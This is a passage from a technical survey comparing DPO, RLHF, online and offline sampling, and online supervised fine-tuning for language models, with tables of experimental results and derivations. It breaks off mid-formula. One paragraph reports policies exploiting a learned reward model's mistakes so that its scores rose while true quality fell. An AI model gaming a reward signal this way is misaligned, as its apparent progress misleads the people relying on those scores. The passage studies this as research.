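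They also tested how much this affects a policy. Each version of iterative DPO started from a Gemma-2B policy already trained with offline DPO on UltraFeedback and used a judge trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Judge of the policy's samples | Before DPO | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
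| DPO's implicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Two rounds of training added 3.8 points with the explicit judge and 1.0 with the implicit one. Both runs used the same loss and sampling procedure, so most of the gain depended on having a separate judge. The policy still learned from that judge's assessments of its own samples.

The gap between implicit and explicit reward models also appears on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. An implicit reward model from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with DPO averages 55.4%. Two explicit models also based on Llama-3.1-8B reach 64.7% and 68.0%, though they learned from different data.

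But the cause may have little to do with how hard it is to write good answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward model can judge correctly even if its policy can't write correct answers. The model can reward every correct answer more than every wrong one by some margin $\delta$ while its policy is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write a correct answer. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still need billions.

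A test on Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Although its policy generated no correct routes, the implicit reward model, built on Pythia-1B, told correct routes from incorrect ones on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

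Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit models to their sensitivity to exact wording. An update to an explicit model raises the scores of answers whose hidden representations resemble the chosen answer's, and these representations tend to capture meaning. The effect of an update to an implicit model also depends on the specific tokens. It can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer, because different words compete for probability at the same position. In a small test where the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, both models ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%.

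They then trained both kinds on ordinary datasets, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
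| RewardMATH | Mathematics answers in another style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model is much better when the wording changes, but the implicit one is 10 points better when they are trained on chat data and tested on mathematics and code. This qualifies Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models generalise better.

Swamy and colleagues take the lower accuracy of local reward models as a sign that generating is harder than verifying. Razin and colleagues accept that this may help explain why DPO policies write worse answers than RLHF policies, but conclude that it doesn't explain why local reward models judge answers less accurately. Their account still favours RLHF, since a policy that relies on wording will learn less from the same preferences. Explicit reward models also separate good and bad answers by wider margins, which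 the same group has linked to easier reinforcement learning in other work.

### When RLHF and DPO differ in theory

The equivalence theorems assume models that can represent whatever training requires. Shi and colleagues work out what happens without that assumption, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
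| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; equal if the two classes are equivalent |

Experiments with GPT-2-large, a model of 774 million parameters, compared RLHF with online DPO when either the policy or the reward model was limited. RLHF with an exact reward won when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO won when the reward model was weakened instead. The benefit of a separate reward model therefore depends on its quality.

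*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes a limited policy worse. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely, and can make the best answer more likely only by making the second-best less likely.

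Suppose almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. DPO fits that pair by making answer 1 more likely. With $\beta=10$ it ends near $\theta=0.1$, which lowers the probability of the best answer from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 1.00 to 0.97. A reward model with enough data learns all three rewards. RLHF then moves $\theta$ to about −0.05, and the average reward rises to 1.02. The reference model covers every answer equally, so poor coverage doesn't explain why DPO does worse.

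Choosing different pairs also fixes the example. If the starting policy sampled the pairs, all three comparisons would be equally common, and DPO would end at about $\theta=-0.04$, close to the RLHF solution. On-policy sampling can therefore provide much of the reward model's benefit, by making the policy fit the comparisons that matter for its own answers. But Shi and colleagues construct a case where the policy is limited and online DPO does worse than RLHF even with a specially designed sampler. They also construct one where the reward model and policy have equivalent limitations and online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO.

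With limited data, a reward model can also be cheaper to learn. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers whose quality depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. The squared error of the learned reward then shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a separate reward model},\qquad \frac dn\ \text{ for DPO},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs, leaving constants aside. The reward itself is simple, but a policy also has to learn which first tokens lead to good second tokens, and that function may involve every feature. This supports Swamy and colleagues' main idea under much stronger assumptions. The rate for the reward model requires an estimator that knows the reward is sparse and searches over sets of features, and a practical version has a weaker guarantee. In experiments on a safety dataset with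 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward model's lead grew as the data shrank.

Some theoretical criticisms of DPO don't support using a separate reward model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods have the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the preferred answer the more likely one. That condition fails in the earlier example with two answers, where the RLHF-optimal policy gives A a probability of 43% although people prefer A, yet DPO reaches exactly the same policy. Their warning does apply to anyone who judges training by the DPO loss, which can fall while the policy still favours the worse answer.

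*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and similar losses can't improve a model on prompts where the reference model is weak without moving it away from the best policy on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. But RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in the ideal case, so a separate reward model wouldn't by itself remove this trade-off.

### How the judge's knowledge reaches the policy

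The information argument limits what anyone could learn from the preference pairs with unlimited computation, but it doesn't determine how much of that a particular training run learns. In practice, no computer can score every possible answer, so a policy has to learn from a reward model through a limited number of scored answers. The policy's own samples are a natural choice, because their scores show where its current behavior doesn't match what the reward model scores highly.

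Tang and colleagues' shuffling test is evidence that, under the IPO loss, the timing of those samples matters even when the judge's labels stay the same.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of on-policy sampling, because every run that used the learned reward model also trained on the policy's own answers. A direct test would use the same reward model to relabel the original offline pairs and then run DPO on them. This should recover most of the online gain if the reward model alone is responsible. Otherwise, the policy would need new answers as well as a good reward model.

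## Experiments that vary the loss and the sampling separately

Ivison and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of PPO and DPO. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, and changed one component of preference tuning at a time. They scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering facts, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

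The preference data made the largest difference. DPO on each of 14 public datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, and some datasets left the model worse than before. Replacing DPO with PPO on five of the datasets added 0.7 points on average. Scores rose by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but fell by 2.5 in truthfulness. Growing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters added even less under PPO. The overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 53% to 58%. The larger reward model helped more when it was used only to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, raising the average on the tasks tested from 56.9 to 61.1.

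These figures can't show whether the loss or the sampling matters more. PPO and DPO used the same labelled pairs, but PPO also trained on the model's own new answers, scored by a reward model. The 0.7-point difference therefore combines the effects of the loss, the sampling and the reward model, and one of these could have helped a lot while another hurt. The effect of the data is also hard to interpret, because the 14 datasets differ in their prompts, writers, labellers and size. In a further test on UltraFeedback, the way the labels were made seemed to matter more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers.

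### Different losses on the same offline pairs

A cleaner way to measure the effect of the loss is to keep the dataset fixed and change only the loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Every run started from the same SFT model and used the same offline pairs, and they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss.

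They divide the losses into two groups. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the scores that a policy implies for the chosen and the rejected answer, such as the log-ratios to the reference model that DPO uses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores, whereas a pointwise loss pushes each score in its own direction:

$$\text{pairwise: }\ -\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big),\qquad \text{pointwise: }\ -\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

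Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (which scores an answer by its odds and needs no reference model) are pairwise. The other four losses, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise.

| Model and test | SFT start | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR summaries, win rate | 35.6% | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
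| Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard, win rate | 2.6% | 19.0–21.5% | 13.5–17.3% |

The choice of loss hardly mattered on summaries. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one with both the 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, so chance alone would produce this result for a given model about once in 70 times. How the score was defined made no consistent difference.

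Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity, because these losses keep raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected one's even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. A small model on a hard task has no capacity to spare for this, while a large model on an easy task has plenty, so pointwise and pairwise losses should differ mainly between these extremes. Their further experiments support this explanation, but only for offline training.

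Both groups of losses make rejected answers less likely, so this comparison only tests different ways of penalising them. Another of their experiments is a better test of the penalty itself. They ran SFT on UltraFeedback, then preference tuning on the same dataset. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.7% after SFT and 23.4% after DPO. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that offline DPO beats SFT on the chosen answers, although here the DPO model had also trained for longer.

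*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 20 DPO variants on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, running each five times. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the problems. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better, and SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li estimates that changing the loss is worth about 1 point and moving from offline to online training about 9.

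Neither estimate isolates its factor well. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, but even this lead was not significant in the corrected test, so the experiment could easily have missed gains of a point or two. The 9-point difference comes from comparing DPO with a version of GRPO that differs in both the loss and the sampler.

Li's comparison of SFT with DPO has a similar problem. At 1.5 billion parameters SFT scored higher, 54.4% to 49.1%, but it trained on the dataset's own solutions while DPO trained on pairs the model had generated. At 7 billion parameters DPO scored higher, 83.9% to 76.4%. Part of that reversal came from answer format, since reading the answers more leniently raised SFT's score by 3.9 points. On MATH, which is harder, the five methods tested at the smaller size scored within 0.54 points of each other.

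### Tuning can outweigh the choice of loss

Li used default settings for every variant, which may explain SimPO's poor result. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so a log-probability gap of 50 between two 100-token answers shrinks to 0.5. Li gave it the same $\beta$ as DPO, 0.1, which reduces the gap to 0.05, a tenth of SimPO's target margin of 0.5. The loss then gives almost equal weight to pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it doesn't. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, it had the best ArenaHard score of all eight losses on Mistral 7B. But untuned SimPO also came first in Li's experiment at 7 billion parameters, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

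Tuning can affect results more than the choice of loss does. ASFT originally had no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points, while the eight tuned losses ended within 5.4 points of each other on the same task. A researcher who compared a tuned new loss with the original ASFT would have reported a large improvement.

The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because DPO's loss depends on $\beta$ and the gap $h_\theta$ only through their product. A run with $\beta=0.01$ and a gap of 20 has the same loss, 0.598, as one with $\beta=0.02$ and a gap of 10, though the first policy has moved much further from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two DPO runs whose losses coincide but whose length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 differ by about 14 points. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape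 of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the settings that minimise validation loss correlate only weakly with the best settings for benchmarks, and recommends tuning DPO separately for each model, dataset and evaluation.

The choice of pairs can also change the ranking. In several experiments in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, DPO did better with two random answers than with the best and worst of six.

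### Two losses, each trained offline and online

None of these experiments shows whether the loss that works best offline also works best online. Testing that requires varying both the loss and the sampling in the same experiment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did this in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

They first fine-tuned each model on 100,000 answers from a larger NVIDIA model. For the offline data, the fine-tuned model generated several answers to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the online runs, the current policy generated the answers. A 340-billion-parameter reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, was used in place of human judgement to score the answers in both kinds of run and to evaluate the finished policies.

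The design removes two of the usual confounds. The same judge labels both sets of answers, and the starting model writes the offline ones, so the offline data match the policy when training begins. Besides fresher samples, online training still has the advantage of new information from the judge about each new answer.

Both of the main losses make the policy's implied rewards match the judge's. For $K$ answers to one prompt, let

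$$a_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x)},\qquad b_k=\eta\,r(x,y_k),$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\eta$ sets its scale. The squared loss compares each value with the average of the other answers' values, and the softmax loss first turns the values into probabilities:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sq}}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_k-\hat b_k\big)^2,\qquad \hat a_k=a_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}a_j,$$

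$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{soft}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k^b\log\frac{q_k^b}{q_k^a},\qquad q_k^a=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

with $\hat b_k$ and $q_k^b$ defined in the same way from the judge's scores. On fresh samples, the squared loss is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a version of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other answers as its baseline.

The two losses weight the same answers differently. Suppose four answers have scaled scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and training has just begun, so every $a_k$ is zero. The squared loss gives them weights in the ratio +2, 0, −1 and −1. The softmax loss gives +0.56, −0.14, −0.21 and −0.21. Multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply the squared loss's weights by ten, but the softmax loss's weights can never exceed 1 in size. A single prompt with badly scaled scores can therefore disturb training much more under the squared loss.

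The results below are win rates against the SFT model on held-out chatbot prompts, as scored by the 340-billion-parameter judge. Every run used four answers per prompt.

| Model | Loss | Offline | Online | Gain from online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Softmax | 70.2% | 78.6% | 8.4 points |
| 8B | Squared | 60.1% | 77.9% | 17.8 points |
| 8B | *Gap between losses* | 10.1 points | 0.7 points | |
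| 70B | Softmax | 77.1% | 85.7% | 8.6 points |
| 70B | Squared | 76.1% | 78.5% | 2.4 points |
| 70B | *Gap between losses* | 1.0 points | 7.2 points | |

Online training did better than offline training in all four comparisons, but the size of its advantage depended on the loss. The gap between the losses almost vanished online with the 8-billion-parameter model and grew with the 70-billion-parameter one, so the effects of the loss and the sampler don't simply add up. Researchers who tested only one of the models could have concluded either that the loss hardly matters once the samples are fresh or that it matters even more, depending on the model.

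The result for the smaller model is more reliable. Sun and colleagues averaged three runs at that size but could do only one per setting at the larger size, where several runs with the squared loss crashed. The pattern at 70 billion parameters also depends on the test prompts. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the gap between the losses was already 7.6 points offline and grew only to 9.4 online. With the smaller model, the gap shrank on those prompts too, from 8.5 points to 3.1.

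The amount of training and tuning also differed. Offline runs used a batch size of 256 and went through all the prompts once, while the 70-billion-parameter online runs used a batch size of 64 and stopped after at most 250 steps, or 13% of the prompts. Online training therefore performed better with less data. But Sun and colleagues searched over learning rates for the smaller model's online runs and kept the rate fixed for offline runs. They also chose the best online checkpoint from those taken every 10 steps, compared with every 50 for offline runs.

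Fresh samples didn't make up for a poorly performing loss. At 70 billion parameters, offline DPO reached 81.7%, while online training with the squared loss reached 78.5%. DPO's data came from the same model and judge, using the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random answer as rejected. The best online run still beat DPO by 4 points.

Repeating offline training closed that gap. In each new round, the latest policy generated a new dataset and became the reference model. With the softmax loss, the larger model's win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3% over three offline rounds, compared with 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.1% over three online rounds. The later rounds added new prompts as well as newly sampled answers, so not all of the improvement comes from resampling.

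### Online training with a learned judge

The online gains disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the offline preference data, a setup closer to ordinary practice. The online policies beat the SFT model only 57.3% of the time at 8 billion parameters and about 53% at 70 billion. Offline DPO, which learned directly from preference data labelled by the original judge, reached 70.5% and 81.7%.

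The policies were exploiting the learned judge's mistakes, so its scores kept rising while the original judge's scores fell. Sun and colleagues used the original judge to choose the best checkpoint, and the results would probably have been worse otherwise. The two losses also produced equal results (57.3% each with the smaller model), so neither better optimisation nor fresh samples could compensate for a judge that rewarded the wrong answers.

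This is strong evidence against the view that a separate reward model by itself produces the gain, because optimising against one did much worse here than DPO. Swamy and colleagues got a gain from a reward model trained on the offline pairs, but their policy generated all its answers in one batch before training, so training had less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. Sun and colleagues also used a simple recipe for the learned judge and left better ones to future work. The evidence is still compatible with a weaker version of the reward-model view, that online training can help a great deal but only if the judge stays accurate on the policy's new answers.

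When the judge is accurate, the results support the sampling explanation, since online training improved both losses at both sizes. But the experiment can't show how much of that improvement came from better-matched answers and how much from the extra judgements. Giving the offline run the same number of new judgements, on answers from the starting model, would help to separate the two effects.

The study does not really test whether penalising worse answers matters, because every loss in it lowers the probability of some answers. The 10-point offline gap at 8 billion parameters is between two ways of setting the weights. Measuring the effect of the penalty itself would also require online and offline SFT.

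### All four combinations in image generation

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) includes all four combinations of SFT or DPO with offline or online data, but for images instead of text. The model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates an image from a prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The offline data came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which people chose between two generated images. For the online data, the current model made eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers ranked them. DPO trained on the best and worst of the eight, while SFT trained only on the preferred images.

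The same five scorers compared each trained model's images with the original model's. The table below gives each trained model's win rate, averaged across the scorers, where 50% means no improvement.

| | Offline data | Online data |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| **DPO** | 65.1% | 74.9% |

Training on the model's own samples helped DPO by about 10 points and hurt SFT by about 20. DPO was 24 points better than SFT online but 6 points worse offline. Hu and colleagues write that offline SFT still does worse than preference-optimisation methods, but in their results it beats offline DPO on four of the five scorers, by only 0.1 points on one of them.

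Poor image quality probably explains why online SFT did so badly. To save time, the online runs used only 10 denoising steps, which often gives poor pictures. SFT trains the model to reproduce its training images, including any blur or distortion. If both images in a DPO pair have the same flaw, the flaw largely cancels in the comparison, and the model can still learn from what made one image better than the other. With a larger model, SDXL, online SFT fell below the original model, averaging 43.1% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while online DPO reached 74.2%.

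The labels also came from different sources. People judged the offline pairs, while the scorers used in the evaluation also labelled the online images. This favours the online runs and may explain part of online DPO's lead over offline DPO. It can't explain why online SFT failed, since SFT had the same advantage. Comparing the two online runs is the most informative comparison in the table, because both methods learned from images made and ranked in the same way. It shows that a penalty can matter a lot when even the best available samples are poor.

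The failure of online SFT probably depends on those poor samples. Language models can do well with a positive-only loss when a reliable check removes the bad answers. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model learned to solve problems in fewer words by training only on its own answers that were correct and short enough. When it drew new samples throughout training, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. When it used the same loss and filter but drew new samples only at the start of each of seven rounds, its answers became only slightly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

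## Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples

Online SFT trains only on the model's own best answers. If fresh samples produce most of the gain from preference tuning, online SFT should recover most of that gain without PPO or a contrastive loss. When answers are either right or wrong, a short calculation shows that online SFT and REINFORCE push the model in the same direction on average.

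### Why the penalty cancels on fresh samples

Suppose the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no KL penalty. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers to one prompt and $\pi_\theta(S)$ the chance that the model writes one of them. Without a baseline, the REINFORCE gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(S)\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,y\in S\big].$$

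The average on the right is the direction in which SFT moves the model when the model trains on its own correct answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves the same equivalence and adds that mixing in correct answers from another source amounts to REINFORCE with extra, reweighted terms for that source.

REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline $b$ from every reward, which gives wrong answers a negative weight. But the baseline changes the average update by

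$$-b\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=-b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

In this example, the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only B is correct. The average reward, 0.3, is a natural baseline. The table shows the average change to each logit for a step of size 1.

| Source of the answers | Baseline | A | B | C |
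|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | none | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| The model itself | 0.3 | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Each answer equally often | none | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Each answer equally often | 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

With the baseline and the model's own samples, A's logit changes by −0.072 from penalties on A, −0.126 from rewards for B and +0.018 from penalties on C. These add up to −0.18, the same change as without penalties.

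The cancellation fails when the answers don't come from the model itself. A sampler that draws all three answers equally often produces C a third of the time, although the model writes it only a tenth of the time. The baseline then penalises C too often and A too rarely, which weakens the push against A, the model's usual mistake.

### What the calculation leaves out

On fresh samples the baseline only reduces noise, but the reduction can be large. In the example, the update to B's logit from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.32 without the baseline and 0.18 with it. Online SFT, which has no baseline, would therefore need about three times as many samples to learn B equally reliably. The noise is easiest to see on a prompt that the model always answers correctly, where the average update is zero but online SFT still raises the probability of whichever answers it happened to sample.

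The calculation also covers only one step. Once the model has changed, the remaining samples in the batch are slightly out of date, and the baseline starts to affect the average direction.

The methods can also weight prompts differently. REINFORCE multiplies each prompt's SFT direction by the model's success rate, $\pi_\theta(S)$, while an online SFT recipe that keeps one correct answer per prompt counts every solved prompt equally. GRPO usually divides a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which doubles the REINFORCE update at a 50% success rate and multiplies it by about ten at 1% or 99%.

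Best-of-$N$ selection changes the weights again. With four samples in the example, the model writes B at least once 76% of the time, so B enters the training data far more often than its 30% share of the samples. If rewards are graded, matching REINFORCE requires weighting each answer by its reward, but best-of-$N$ keeps only the top answer, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others. Positive-only methods can therefore do worse on graded rewards even when their samples are fresh. Building the rewards into a supervised loss isn't always enough either. Tajwar and colleagues report that on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, supervised objectives that weighted answers or conditioned on their rewards did no better than regular SFT, while offline DPO and PPO did best.

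### Online SFT compared with reinforcement learning

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* simplifies GRPO by removing the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the baseline, and by giving a reward of 1 to answers that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. These changes reduce GRPO to SFT on the model's own rewarded answers. The experiments used two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their results over five mathematics benchmarks. ThinkPrune, L1 and LASER are reinforcement learning methods that also reward shorter reasoning.

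| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| L1 | 57.8% | 2,268 | 67.3% | 2,356 |
| LASER | 59.8% | 4,909 | 72.8% | 3,660 |

ThinkPrune is the closest comparison because it uses the same kind of 0/1 reward. On-policy SFT gave more accurate and shorter answers, used about half the memory and time per step, and finished in roughly 30% of the time. The paper suggests that ThinkPrune does worse because it penalises correct answers that run slightly over the length limit. On fresh samples, however, the penalties that come from subtracting the mean reward should cancel on average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its KL penalty or differences in tuning are more likely causes.

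On-policy SFT depends on fresh samples that follow the policy's own probabilities. Drawing answers at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.6, which favours the model's most likely tokens, made the answers far too short and lowered accuracy. Temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5 made training unstable. In another run, dividing each answer's loss by its length gave short answers too much weight, and both length and accuracy fell to almost zero after about 250 steps.

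This task suits a positive-only loss because the models could already solve the problems at length and only had to produce their shorter solutions more often. The training did not make them noticeably better at mathematics.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests RAFT on reasoning tasks and finds that training only on correct samples is competitive with GRPO and PPO. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, rather than to normalising rewards. Its own method, Reinforce-Rej, also discards prompts whose answers are all correct, which made training more stable and improved performance at the same KL divergence. This agrees with the calculation above, since prompts the model always gets right contribute only noise.

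### Making fixed answers more like the model's own

Online SFT takes a lot of compute, and the model can't learn from problems it never solves. Several researchers have therefore tried to make expert answers more like the model's own samples, or to make the updates based on those answers more like on-policy updates.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, begin by measuring how well a token fits the model. If $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $H(p)$ its entropy, the score of token $x$ is

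$$\varphi(x)=\log p(x)+H(p).$$

Adding the entropy to a token's log-probability corrects for places where many continuations are reasonable and every token is therefore fairly improbable. Tokens sampled from the model score zero on average. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they score +0.39, −0.31 and −1.40. Text from another source $q$ averages $-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ only when $q$ and $p$ have equal entropy, though Zhang and colleagues state the result without this condition. Text that always used the most probable of the three tokens would average +0.39, so the score can miss text that is more predictable than the model's own.

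Their first method, In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), multiplies each token's SFT loss by $p(x)^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma=e^{-\varphi(x)}$. The three tokens get weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0001, so the one that fits the model worst barely affects training. Their second method, Hinted Decoding, rewrites expert solutions. It runs the model both with and without the expert solution in context and combines the two predictions at every token. The prediction made with the solution determines the token when it is confident, but when it is uncertain, usually about style, the prediction made without the solution gets more weight.

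The table gives average scores on competition mathematics and on other mathematics for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The "own samples" runs drew 16 answers per problem before training.

| Training | Base model, competition | Base model, other | Instruct model, competition | Instruct model, other | GPU hours, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 42.1% | 33.5% | 52.3% | 0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 23.9% | 44.2% | 30.1% | 48.3% | 33 |
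| SFT on own samples | 23.6% | 42.9% | 34.2% | 53.2% | 191 |
| DPO on own samples | 22.4% | 46.0% | 34.5% | 52.4% | 198 |
| Hinted Decoding, then SFT | 25.5% | 45.1% | 36.6% | 53.4% | 140 |
| Hinted Decoding, then IDFT | 27.4% | 47.1% | 36.2% | 53.5% | 135 |

SFT and DPO on the model's own samples differ by at most 1.2 points in three of the four comparisons, and neither is consistently better. In the fourth, the base model on other mathematics, DPO leads by 3.1 points. On the instruct model, replacing DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the model's own raises SFT's score by 4 to 5 points, much more than changing the loss does.

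Hinted Decoding with plain SFT beats DPO in three of the four columns, but it also uses DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems that the model failed, whereas DPO uses only the model's attempts. The result shows that a positive-only loss can work well on suitable data. Zhang and colleagues warn that it doesn't show SFT can replace reinforcement learning from human preferences, because they tested only problems with objectively correct answers.

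Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, move the sampling inside the loss. At each position in an expert answer, the model draws 256 candidates for the next token. A candidate that matches the expert's token earns a reward of 1, and any other earns $c$, normally −0.1. If the candidates come from the model's ordinary distribution, the average gradient at a position with expert token $x$ is

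$$(1-c)\,p(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x)+c\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(a)\big],$$

and the second term is zero. The method is then SFT with each token weighted by the model's own probability for it, and the penalty on wrong tokens only changes the size of the step.

The experimental results are largely consistent with this. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.0% after SFT, 45.6% after one-token rollout with no penalty, 45.6% with $c=-0.1$ and 46.5% with $c=-1$. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 34.5%, 35.3%, 35.8% and 35.1%. The penalty accounts for little of the improvement over SFT, although Ming and colleagues interpret the small gains from $c=-0.1$ as evidence that negative samples are crucial. The penalty may have some effect because they sampled at a temperature of 1.3. This overproduces rare tokens, so the penalty also makes the model's distribution slightly sharper.

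Across five models, the default version of one-token rollout beat SFT on mathematics by 1.2 to 8.6 points and took about the same time to train. Ming and colleagues did not compare it with DPO or reinforcement learning. They used one learning rate throughout, which matters because weighting tokens by their probability shrinks the updates. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which applies the same probability weighting directly. On their base model, it scored 17.1% on competition mathematics and 31.3% on other mathematics, well below ordinary SFT. One-token rollout also samples only the next token from the model, and all the preceding tokens come from the expert.

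A more thorough rewriting method comes from Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*. Their target is the distribution of correct answers that the starting model would write, even on problems where it almost never writes one. The procedure begins with an answer $y$ that the model wrote while looking at the expert's solution. It picks a random point in the answer and has the model rewrite everything after it, again with the solution in view. It accepts the new version $y'$ with probability

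$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y\mid y')}{p(y)\,\kappa(y'\mid y)}\right),$$

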